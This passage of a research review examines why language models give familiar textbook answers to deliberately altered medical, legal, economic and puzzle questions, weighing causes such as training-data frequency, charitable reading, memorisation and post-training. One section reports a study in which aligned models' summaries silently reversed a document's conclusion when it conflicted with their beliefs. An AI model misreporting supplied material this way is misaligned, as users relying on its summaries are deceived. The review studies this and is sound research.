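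The improvement suggests that some errors came from evidence that the model had not looked up or had not compared properly. It is little evidence of why, because the system gained outside knowledge and practice on the same 49 diseases along with a stricter procedure. Its reasoning in the chest-pain case is also doubtful. It reached the intended diagnosis partly by treating the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, and it counted a previous collapsed lung as a match although the altered account mentions one only in the patient's family.

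### Do stronger priors explain the errors?

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that more capable models learn the statistical regularities of medicine so well that they become overconfident in their first impression and filter out evidence against it. This is close to the frequency explanation, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit it, since both had high accuracy on the original questions and high bias trap rates.

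Other results in the same study fit less well. Among the Qwen3 models, the one with 14 billion parameters had a bias trap rate of 54 per cent, against 43 per cent for those with 32 and 235 billion. Chen and colleagues report no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. Weak models can also have low rates without being good at using evidence. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, kept the old diagnosis in only 37 per cent of the pairs whose original it had solved, but it was right on the altered version in just 21 per cent. Its bias trap rate was lower because its mistakes were scattered over other diseases.

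Chen and colleagues did not measure the models' priors, either by counting diseases in training text or by asking the models how probable each diagnosis was before giving them the distinguishing finding. They infer strong priors from high error rates, and in places this reasoning is circular because they use the inferred priors to explain the same pattern of errors. In one passage, they describe influenza as a common disease that misleads models about rarer ones. In another, they say the models' varying performance on influenza suggests that its statistical priors are weaker.

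A better test would compare errors on cases altered in opposite directions. Researchers would choose a common and a rare disease with overlapping symptoms, then alter some cases of each so that the other becomes the correct diagnosis. In both directions, the unchanged symptoms still suggest the original diagnosis, so the error rates should be equal if nothing else affects the answers. The frequency explanation predicts that models will mistake the rare disease for the common one more often than the reverse.

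An invented example shows how large the difference could be. If the unchanged symptoms favour the old diagnosis by 3 to 1 and the new finding favours the new diagnosis by 6 to 1, the odds for the old diagnosis are 3 / 6 = 0.5 to 1, or 33 per cent, whether it is the common disease or the rare one. If the model also favours the common disease by 3 to 1 because it appears more often in text, the result depends on which disease is the old diagnosis. The odds for the old diagnosis rise to 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent, if it is the common disease, and fall to 3 / (3 × 6) = 0.17 to 1, or 14 per cent, if it is the rare one.

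MedEinst has enough pairs to try this test, provided the exchanged findings are equally strong evidence in both directions. A difference would still not be a fault in itself, because doctors also favour common diseases, with good reason. The test would be most useful with diseases that people write about far more often than doctors see them. Glioblastoma may be one, because its abbreviation is much more prominent in training collections than in the hospital notes that Jia and colleagues examined.

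### Familiar and invented law

Researchers can invent a statute more easily than a realistic disease. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested a version of GPT-3 on both real and invented statutes. The real ones came from SARA, a set of questions about nine sections of the US tax code. A typical question gives the dates of Alice and Bob's marriage and divorce, and the model has to decide whether a certain subsection applies to Alice in 2012.

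GPT-3 answered at best 71 of 100 such questions correctly, where guessing would get about 50. Given only a section's text, it identified the exact section for eight of these nine sections, but for only 13 per cent of 530 sections drawn at random from the whole federal code. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that the nine come up often in the training text because they are central to personal taxes. However, SARA's wording differs slightly from the law's. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that SARA's creators edited the sections moderately to make them self-contained and unambiguous.

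The invented statutes define nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and each of these has its own subsection listing what it covers. Alexis is a "portle", which the statute lists under "parkinse". When asked whether the subsection on "soultratessly" applies to her, GPT-3 incorrectly answered yes. It answered 78 per cent of questions correctly on the simplest statutes of this kind and about 70 per cent on somewhat longer ones. Two worked examples raised its score on the simplest statutes to 100 per cent.

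The real sections are longer and more complicated than the invented ones, and many of the questions about them involve dates and large sums, so the scores of 71 and 78 per cent don't show that familiarity did harm. The invented statutes are more informative about link four of the explanation, the claim that frequency accounts for professional errors. No training text can have paired "portle" with a subsection, yet GPT-3 still made basic mistakes. In 2,204 of 2,272 errors on statutes and equivalent sentences with nonsense words, it said that a provision applied when it didn't.

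GPT-3 made a similar mistake with the real tax code when it placed a stepmother under the provision for parents, although the next provision covers step-parents. The model also confused neighbouring provisions in the invented statutes, where neither was familiar, so the stepmother error may not be a case of a familiar category displacing the right one. On the invented statutes it also tended to answer "yes", which could come from how often such questions have that answer, but not from the frequency of any particular case.

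When GPT-3 had no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step, adding the statute to the prompt raised its score on the tax questions from 38 to 71 per cent. The model therefore used the text it was given. But that text mostly agreed with the law in its training data, so the result doesn't show which the model would follow if the two conflicted.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed numbers in SARA's tax rules so that the law in the prompt no longer matched the real tax code. They kept the taxpayers' circumstances the same and recomputed the correct answers with a logic program. In other versions, they kept the rules and changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30 per cent, which can bring a taxpayer under a different provision.

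Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which DeepSeek-R1 answered 92 per cent of SARA's yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with GPT-3's 71 per cent. To test whether models had been exposed to the questions before, they showed each model several near-identical wordings, asked which was the original, and corrected for models' preferences for certain answer positions. They conclude that previous exposure had inflated scores and that models were unstable when rules and cases changed.

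That fits the frequency explanation, but it fits others too. The measures only show whether an answer is right, so a wrong tax bill could come from the old rule or from faulty arithmetic. Comparing each wrong amount with the amount due under the original rule would distinguish these causes. The changed yes-or-no questions are also hard in themselves, because the false statements give a tax bill only 1 to 5 per cent away from the correct one.

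### Famous cases and false premises

The evidence that familiarity matters is clearer for court decisions, though it concerns memory rather than altered facts. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models more than 800,000 questions about US federal cases, such as which judge wrote an opinion or whether the court affirmed the decision below. On direct questions with checkable answers, the rate of false information ranged from 58 per cent (GPT-4) to 88 per cent (Llama 2).

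Dahl and colleagues measured a Supreme Court case's prominence by its position in the network of citations between cases. Models made fewer errors about more prominent cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the error rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence, so the improvement was mainly in the most prominent cases. The models also did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases, and worst on cases from the district courts, where most litigation begins.

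Prominence is only a stand-in for training-data frequency, and some results don't follow prominence. Among the regional and specialised appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. They did best on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and struggled with the oldest and the newest. Mentions of the newest cases may not have had time to accumulate in the training text, but confirming this would require a count of documents.

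One result resembles answer override more closely. When asked who wrote the majority opinion in a Supreme Court case, each model named a few justices far more often than it should have. Some were the most recognisable names, as training-data frequency would predict, but others were harder to explain. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, while PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

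Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with a false premise. They asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, or for the year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it has never overruled. The models often answered as if the premise were true. Llama 2 seldom did, but it often produced the false claim that the case or the judge did not exist.

The models here accepted too much from the prompt, whereas in answer override they give too little weight to what the prompt says. A model with either weakness can fail a professional user, and fixing one could worsen the other. The frequency explanation is consistent with both if the false premises mostly concern cases the model knows too little about to contradict them. It predicts that models will accept fewer false premises about famous cases. The higher error rates for lower courts fit that prediction but are not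 a direct test of it.

### Guilty verdicts that survive a changed fact

The closest legal counterpart to MedEinst is *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which presents 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one version establish the charge. The other version changes a single decisive condition, so that the conduct no longer meets the definition of the offence, the conduct was lawful in the circumstances, or the accused is not culpable. The model has to say whether the facts establish the charge. Wang and colleagues call the tendency to answer yes to both versions "guilty bias".

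They measure two errors. The false-guilty rate is the share of altered cases in which the model still finds the charge established, and the false-not-guilty rate is the share of original cases in which it does not. The second rate is needed because a model could lower the first just by becoming more lenient, even where the facts establish guilt. MedEinst partly guards against the same problem by counting only pairs in which the model solved the original case.

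Wang and colleagues also recorded how Qwen3-8B's internal state just before the answer differed between the two versions of pairs it had solved. Adding that difference to the model's internal state on altered cases it had got wrong pushed it towards the correct verdict, most clearly in the middle layers. A shift tailored to each case and to the kind of condition that had changed could reverse 71 to 83 per cent of the false-guilty answers, but it also weakened correct guilty verdicts in the matched original cases.

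So the model has an internal distinction between the two verdicts that carries over from the pairs it solves to the pairs it fails. This does not show that the model had correctly processed the changed condition in the cases it got wrong, because the researchers supplied the shift from outside. It also does not explain why the model tended towards guilty verdicts.

The model may give false-guilty answers because it has learned that a particular set of facts goes with a particular charge, as the frequency explanation assumes, or because it has learned that findings of guilt are common whatever the charge. Sorting the 261 charges by how often they appear in the training text would help to separate these possibilities. With the difficulty of the cases held equal, a higher rate of false-guilty answers for common charges would favour the first explanation, while equal rates for common and rare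 charges would suggest a general tendency to answer guilty.

A second part of the dataset includes cases that contain only an accusation and no supporting facts. If a model finds the charge established in such a case, it can't be matching a familiar set of facts, since the case has none. This part also includes shortened cases that still contain enough facts to establish the charge, so a model can't succeed by acquitting whenever the description is short.

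### An economics exam with irrelevant additions

In economics, the largest of these experiments alters the question without changing the correct answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining. Each problem has one verified answer and appears in two versions, the second of which adds a "red herring", a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but isn't.

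The models answered 58.7 per cent of the clean problems correctly. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by a negligible 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop caused by the red herring. That drop did not differ detectably between models that reason by default and those that don't.

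None of these problems is an altered case, because the standard answer remains right. A model that ignored the added passage and solved the problem in the usual way would still have answered correctly. The experiment therefore shows models giving new text too much influence, which is the opposite of answer override, where they give it too little. It is strong evidence that the models' economic reasoning is fragile, but it does not show that familiar answers displace correct ones.

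Akimitsu presents the red herring as a way to separate recall of a familiar pattern from working out the answer, but it can do so only partly. The problems are private and in their current form appear in no public source, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. However, the added passage might disrupt the model's calculation, or it might prompt the answer to a different standard problem. Only the second effect would resemble the one described by the frequency explanation. Checking whether the wrong answers match the solutions to similar well-known problems would distinguish the two.

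Akimitsu also asked the models to rate the difficulty of each clean problem without solving it. The red herring lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems they rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. If models rate problems as easy because they look familiar, this difference might mean that familiarity makes a red herring more likely to mislead them. But the hardest group also contained three times as many problems that a model never solved (42 against 14 per cent), and a red herring cannot lower accuracy on those. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had solved less than half the time, the relation between rated difficulty and lost accuracy was about half as strong. The ratings also don't measure how often similar problems occur in training text, and they were only weakly related to whether a model got the problem right.

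A real altered case in economics would change a condition that the result depends on. *EconCausal* (2025) has a suitable format. It gives a model a context, a treatment and an outcome, and the model must say whether the treatment raises the outcome, lowers it, has no significant effect or has mixed effects. One task shows the same or a comparable treatment and outcome in several contexts, possibly with different effects, and the model must predict the effect in a new context. Researchers could choose treatments whose usual effect is well known and contexts in which that effect reverses, and count how often each treatment appears in text with its usual effect. If models gave the usual answer more often for the most frequently discussed treatments, and the contexts were equally clear, economics would have the comparison that the medical and legal studies still lack.

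## Other causes of the same error

Frequency may not explain all of models' textbook answers, even if models turned out to fail most on altered versions of common cases. A model may be unable to work out what the changed fact implies, or may treat it as a typing error. Post-training may have taught it ways of answering that suit ordinary questions. Sometimes the textbook answer is defensible because the alteration is too weak to change the correct answer or because the answer key is wrong. Several of these causes can affect the same answer, so a test score alone cannot separate them.

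### Knowledge that is missing or unused

A model without the knowledge that a glass eye cannot react to light has no basis for dropping the suspicion of a stroke. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* tested for this gap with separate questions about the relevant knowledge. The study used ten problems of each of four kinds. Each problem gives a clinical description and a statement, and the model must decide whether the description supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

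In one problem, a woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. According to the statement, the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. Two true-or-false questions then test the knowledge behind the problem. One is the true statement that this dose is unsafe because severe kidney disease raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, and the other is the false statement that the dose is acceptable.

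Six models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, answered 92 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly but only 25 per cent of the main problems. On problems like the metformin one, which combine a drug, a dose and a diagnosis, they scored 4 per cent. The models therefore seem to have had the knowledge they needed for most of the problems they got wrong, and many of the errors could come from a failure to use it.

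The true gap is probably smaller. Guessing among three labels would get about 33 per cent right, so a score of 4 per cent means the models either made the same mistake almost every time or disagreed with the answer key, which is open to dispute. The study defines a contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true in any situation. An unsafe dose of metformin may still lower blood sugar, so "neither" is a defensible answer where the key requires "contradiction". For trials without a comparison group, the template also uses the label "contradiction", but the discussion of the results treats "neutral" as correct.

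A model's failure to use what it knows is also compatible with the frequency explanation, since a strong association between metformin and diabetes could make it ignore the kidneys. Researchers can separate unused knowledge from the effect of frequency by asking for the same inference in an unfamiliar setting. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* did this with reworded puzzles. GPT-4o solved 33 per cent of the altered puzzles in their familiar wording and 52 per cent in the new wording. The familiar wording therefore accounted for about 19 of the 67 percentage points it lost, and the other 48 were still lost in the new wording. For o3, the scores were 75 and 80 per cent. A similar test in medicine would show how many altered cases a model fails even when they do not resemble a textbook case.

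### Reading the change as a slip

Users often want a model to repair a faulty question. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), models solved moderately garbled mathematics problems more accurately when they first rewrote the text. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gives credit for recovering the intended meaning from deliberate typos. Models tested on it also missed alterations to well-known literary passages, as would be expected if their tendency to repair text extended to changes that the writer meant.

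*A model of rational interlocutors* adds that a sensible reader corrects an unreliable speaker more readily than a reliable one. If charitable reading causes answer override, telling the model that the question contains no mistakes should make override much rarer.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested language models on 158 pairs of simple Chinese text problems, each with an original and an altered version. In one original, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The reasoning model o1 solved 86 per cent of the originals and 30 per cent of the altered problems.

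The researchers then assured the models that the problems were correct and told them to follow the literal wording. Across all models, the average loss of accuracy shrank only from 52 to 47 points. On the altered problems, o1's score rose to 41 per cent, while that of Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S fell from 19 to 17 per cent. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems from 82 to 44 per cent and led models to dispute the meaning of ordinary words, such as "fair" in a question about whether a game is fair.

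Models sometimes take an alteration for a mistake in the question, as some of their written output shows. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered competition mathematics problems and famous puzzles. One puzzle concerns a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, whose number never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and produced the familiar Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated that statement as a typo.

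Jang and colleagues also tried three versions of a hint that the problem contained no typing errors. On problems altered from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the hints raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 30 per cent to between 36 and 43 per cent, compared with 73 per cent on the originals. Charitable reading therefore seems to cause some of these errors, but not all. The gains could overstate its role, because the hints may also make a model more careful in general, or understate it, if the model still treats the alteration as a typing error despite the hint, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi.

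Charitable reading also depends partly on frequency. A reader who assumes a question contains a mistake has to guess which question the writer meant, and the most common version is usually the best guess. Making the textbook case rarer should therefore reduce both kinds of error, so researchers can distinguish them only by pointing out the change to the model.

### Habits from instruction data

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on instructions paired with good answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) observes that people write these answers to be correct, tidy and well formatted, and that the questions rarely contain mistakes. The benchmark reverses these conventions in 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives question counts for both languages combined and English scores for o3 at its high reasoning setting, GPT-4.1, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct,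 which came last.

| Task type | What the model has to do | Questions | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that every option is wrong | 90 | 57% | 52% | 27% |
| Intentional textual flaws | Write with a set number of mistakes | 86 | 88% | 45% | 14% |
| Code without comments | Leave out the usual explanations | 198 | 83% | 83% | 76% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give advice without lists or paragraphs | 82 | 68% | 45% | 16% |
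| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 186 | 79% | 31% | 14% |
| Instructional induction | Answer a classic problem with a changed question | 154 | 71% | 52% | 38% |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow only the last of several instructions | 108 | 85% | 56% | 40% |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a text that contains a false statement | 108 | 82% | 64% | 46% |

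Most of these tasks have little to do with altered cases. Adding a bullet point against instructions, for example, is a different error from overlooking a fact about a patient. Instructional induction is the closest task. One of its questions gives the speeds of two friends who run the length of a 400-metre path and asks how far each ran. The speeds are irrelevant, but similar problems normally require a calculation with them.

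Question correction is relevant because exam questions nearly always include a correct option. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total output over 20 days from four options: 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The correct answer, 1,520, is not listed. Given a similar question about the weight of a cup, Claude 4 Opus calculated the correct answer, noted that it was not an option, and chose one of the listed answers anyway.

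Models with extended reasoning generally did better overall. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54 per cent and the ordinary version 40 per cent. But the reasoning version did much worse on question correction (6 against 35 per cent) and somewhat worse on instructional induction (40 against 47 per cent), although in Chinese it did better on instructional induction.

*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to fine-tuning but tested only finished models, so it cannot show whether the habits arose during fine-tuning or during pretraining, where classic word problems are also common. The results do suggest that models can often answer correctly. When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and counted only the best, four of five models approached or passed a score of 90. Some of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses, especially on questions with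 few options.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models learn to guess because most of the tests they are optimised for give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting uncertainty scores nothing. This habit could make a model less likely to postpone a decision about a patient, although in mARC-QA "obtain more history" is an option that can earn the point.

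Yan and colleagues' problems without a solution offer some evidence of a habit of this kind. None of the nine models in their main comparison recognised more than 14 per cent of these problems as unsolvable. When told that the problems were correct and shown one worked example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13 to 58 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3 to 11 per cent. One example cannot have taught GPT-4.5 much mathematics, so its low score must partly have reflected a tendency to treat every problem as solvable. But it may also have started to imitate the example. Testing it on solvable problems with the same prompt would show whether it called those unsolvable too.

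### Departing from a supplied text

Alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models safe and helpful, can also lead a model to misreport what it has been given. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair are almost identical reports of a large study, about 264 words long. One reaches a conclusion that fits what models normally hold to be true, and the other reaches the opposite conclusion. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the conclusion unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is:

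faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with the model − share when it conflicts

The researchers tested 22 models and intermediate versions of models from eight families. When asked simply for a summary, all of them had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 percentage points for an early version of Tulu 3 8B without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was close to zero on political, historical and other subjects where models have no firm belief.

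Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap arose because the developers of Tulu 3 published its intermediate versions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The errors also became harder to notice, as the share of summaries on safety-related topics that silently reversed the document's conclusion rose from 6 to 47 per cent.

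The researchers then ran the Tulu 3 post-training themselves on Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the safety data. Removing that data narrowed the final gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Summaries on safety-related topics became more faithful (by 7.5 points after preference training), but summaries on factual and mathematical topics became slightly less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that departures on plain factual content come mainly from the model's stored knowledge rather than from alignment.

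If so, safety training is a weak explanation for the glass-eye case, which raises no question of harm or misinformation and contradicts no stored fact. Preference training as a whole is harder to dismiss, since it added 11.5 points to the gap even without the safety data. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs to favor faithful summaries, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Changing which responses are rewarded in post-training evidently can change how closely a model follows a text that conflicts with its stored beliefs.

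Researchers could use the same public models to test directly when in training models start giving textbook answers to altered questions. If pretraining frequency is the main cause, the error should already be common before post-training, and more common for cases that appear often in the pretraining text. If the error first appears or increases sharply during fine-tuning or preference training, those stages also contribute to it. Frequency could still play a role there if the instruction data contained many ordinary exam questions.

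### A memorised question or a familiar kind of case

A model may have trained on the exact question that researchers later altered. It could then reproduce the memorized answer without having learned a general association between the symptoms and the diagnosis. This matters in practice because descriptions of hospital patients do not use the wording of published exam questions.

Memorisation is well documented for puzzles. Fascendini and colleagues found that models could complete up to 43 per cent of the genuine riddles in their study almost word for word. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, four people checked the solutions to 97 altered puzzles for material from the originals and found it in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions. In 31 of these, the model reproduced nearly the entire original solution and gave a wrong answer.

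A model can rely on such recall even when its answer is correct. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon. o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it used the algebraic argument from the original proof and never described the meetings.

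The professional tests are less exposed to this problem because Kim and colleagues wrote their own medical questions and the patient accounts in MedEinst were newly generated. Models could not have memorised those exact texts before publication, although they could have learned the clinical patterns behind them.

Rewording a question does not by itself show whether a model memorised that question or associates the answer with a familiar kind of case. Changing the chameleons to football fans who change teams removes both the puzzle's exact wording and its recognisable subject. Researchers would need a version that keeps the subject but changes the wording, such as a drowsy patient on warfarin described in entirely new words. If override disappeared in that version, the model had probably memorised a particular question. If override continued but disappeared once the setting was also unfamiliar,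 the association with the kind of case would be the more likely cause.

### When the common answer is reasonable

A doctor can be right to keep a common diagnosis even when a new finding counts against it. If one disease is 20 times as common as another with the same symptoms, and the finding is five times as likely in the rarer one, the common disease is still four times as probable.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is statistically sensible, because riddles almost always contain one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs one. This reply is convincing for the altered cowboy riddle, which simple addition can solve, but less convincing for a medical case in which the altered finding shifts the odds without settling the diagnosis.

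The severity of different mistakes also matters. If missing a brain bleed is 50 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, the scan is worthwhile whenever the probability of a bleed exceeds about 2 per cent. A model could therefore reasonably recommend the textbook scan even if it rates a bleed as unlikely. But it is doubtful that models reason this way. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* reports that they often judged a frequent mild side effect to be a greater risk than a rarer but far more serious one.

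Researchers could check whether a model is using base rates or following how often a disease appears in text by asking for the probability of each diagnosis separately from the recommended action. They could also state how common each disease is in the clinic and vary that figure. A model that uses base rates correctly should adjust its answer to the figure and drop the common diagnosis when a fact rules it out. A model driven by frequency in text would adjust less.

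### Ambiguous alterations and wrong answer keys

Altering a question well is difficult. Jang and colleagues had a language model write 1,100 altered problems for their mathematics test, and 84 remained after another model and a human expert checked them. Not all the rejected problems were faulty, since the checks also removed alterations that left the answer unchanged. But a test without such checks could contain many questions with no clear answer.

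Answer keys can also be too narrow. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per riddle, but noticed that some genuine riddles also had sensible literal answers and some altered ones had valid inventive answers. Accepting these raised their 100 human participants' accuracy on the genuine riddles from 37 to 51 per cent. The main result held with either key. People solved 81 per cent of the altered riddles, compared with 51 per cent for the models, so faulty questions cannot explain most of the models' errors on those riddles.

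Medical questions need the same comparison with people who know the subject. The five physicians who took mARC-QA disagreed with its key about a third of the time, which could reflect hard questions, mistakes by the physicians or errors in the key. Experts could answer each altered question without seeing the key, and researchers could then repeat the analysis using only the questions on which the experts agreed. If much of the override disappeared, problems with the test would explain part of the original result.

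### Predictions that separate the causes

Researchers could help distinguish these causes by testing an equally difficult case whose textbook version is rarer in the training text, telling the model that the unusual fact is deliberate, or asking it to restate the facts before it answers.

Existing results suggest that neither flagging nor restating will fully fix the error. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report the document faithfully. The overall scores of fifteen models improved by a median of 8.8 points, but five of the models did worse. In Jang and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3-32B's early reasoning reflected the changed condition in 96 per cent of attempts, but only 38 per cent of those attempts ended in the right answer. Restating can even lead a model back to the familiar case. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended to identify altered pictures as famous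 optical illusions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87 per cent on the original picture questions to 15 per cent on the altered ones.

The table gives the expected effect of each change on the number of textbook answers if one cause acted alone.

| Cause | Textbook case is rarer | Change is flagged as deliberate | Model restates the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the case and its answer | Fewer | Somewhat fewer, as the fact gains weight | Facts correct, but the textbook answer often remains |
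| Missing knowledge | No fewer, and perhaps more if the rare case is less well known | No change | Facts correct, answer unchanged |
| Unused knowledge | No change if the inference is equally hard | Little change | Fewer only if the model also states what the fact implies |
| Charitable reading | Fewer, because the usual question is a less likely intention | Far fewer | The model corrects the fact or calls it a typo |
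| Habits from instruction data | No change if the question format stays the same | Fewer if the instruction overcomes the habit | Facts correct, answer still in the usual form |
| Alignment training | No change unless the topic becomes less sensitive | Varies between models | The model may soften or leave out a sensitive claim |
| Memorised question | None if the model never trained on the new question | Somewhat fewer | The original wording may return |
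| Sound use of base rates | Fewer only if the disease is also rarer among patients | No change if the model already accepted the fact | Facts correct, with a reason for keeping the common answer |
| Faulty question or key | No change | No change unless it removes the ambiguity | The restatement may expose the ambiguity |

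## How reasoning training changes sensitivity to probability

Reasoning models usually restate a question and work through it before they answer, even when no prompt tells them to. They learn to do this in a stage of post-training with a different objective from next-word prediction. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more probable. A textbook answer to an altered question gets no reward, however common it is in the pretraining text, but the same answer to the unaltered question gets the full reward, whether the model worked it out or recalled it.

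### How rare long solutions become common

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses this process on a task simple enough for proofs. The model has to give the product of a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The training text contains long solutions, which write out the running product after each number, and short ones, which give only the answer. Each step of a long solution is easy to learn, but learning to give the product of 50 numbers at once would take an impractical amount of data.

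Suppose a share *p* of the solutions is long. After pretraining, the model reproduces that mixture. It writes a long, correct solution with probability *p*, and otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. With greedy decoding, however, it may never write a long solution at all. The first number it writes could be a complete short answer or the start of a running product, so it must next either stop or go on:

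P(stop) = (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

P(go on) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Continuing is more probable only if *p* is above 1/3. Below that, the model's accuracy is no better than chance, even though it can solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning changes the mixture. In the simplest version, the model trains only on those of its own solutions that were correct. All the long ones pass this filter, but only half of the short ones do, so the new share of long solutions is

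*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

and the odds of a long solution double in every round. If 1 per cent of solutions are long at the start, 39 per cent are long after six rounds. That is above the threshold, and greedy decoding now gives the right answer every time. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and observed the same pattern in small transformers. In their experiments on multiplying five-digit numbers, accuracy could rise from almost zero to 100 per cent even when only a tenth of the training examples showed the working.

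Reinforcement learning depends on the model having learned to produce some long solutions during pretraining. With seven-digit numbers and the same small share of long examples, the model did not learn to do this, and reinforcement learning could not make up for it.

The odds of a long solution double because guesses fail half the time. More generally, each round multiplies those odds by the ratio of a long solution's accuracy to a short one's. If the recalled textbook answer is right on 95 per cent of exam questions and careful reasoning on 98 per cent, each round raises the odds of careful reasoning by only 3 per cent, and doubling them takes about 22 rounds. If the trainers altered half of the questions so that the textbook answer failed, the odds would again roughly double each round. These figures are invented and real training is more complicated, but they suggest that reasoning training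 weakens a familiar answer mainly when the training questions include cases where that answer is wrong.

### Restating, working through and checking

A chain of thought could make a model less likely to default to a familiar answer by restating the facts, by replacing one improbable step with several probable ones, or by checking a first answer against the question.

Reasoning models seem to restate problems by default. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning chains consistently open by defining the problem, go through one or more cycles of reasoning and end with a decision. In the nursing-home case, the definition might include the words "he has a glass eye", which would then influence the model's prediction of everything that follows. But restating is not enough on its own, since the models Jang and colleagues tested often registered an altered condition and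 then solved the familiar problem anyway.

Working in steps changes how probable the right answer is. A model is unlikely to write "Send him home" directly after a report about a stroke alert. After a mention of the glass eye, however, it is likely to write "A glass eye does not react to light", and then "so unequal pupils are expected". If three such steps and the final answer each have a probability of 0.95 given the text before them, the model reaches the right answer by this route 81 per cent of the time, even if it would have given that answer only 10 per cent of the time without the steps.

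Reasoning can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models skip their reasoning and answer immediately. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 solved 77 per cent of the problems with its usual reasoning and 3 per cent without it.

Reasoning steps can correct a familiar answer only if the final answer depends on them. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares models that write out the current state of a problem at different intervals. The models that wrote it out most often hardly ever reached a correct answer through incorrect steps. When the researchers inserted a state from a different problem into the chain, these models tended to ignore the earlier reasoning and solve the inserted problem correctly. Chains without written states were no more accurate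 than direct answers. This suggests that, for an altered stroke case, a chain should record what each fact implies for the patient, because with only general remarks about strokes, the model could still answer based on the case's resemblance to a familiar one.

Checking an answer after reaching it appears to contribute least. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and examined the reasoning that followed the first answer. More than 90 per cent of these later passages left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. This extra reasoning used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Many first answers were already right and needed no correction, and the count excludes mistakes that a model fixed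 before giving its first answer.

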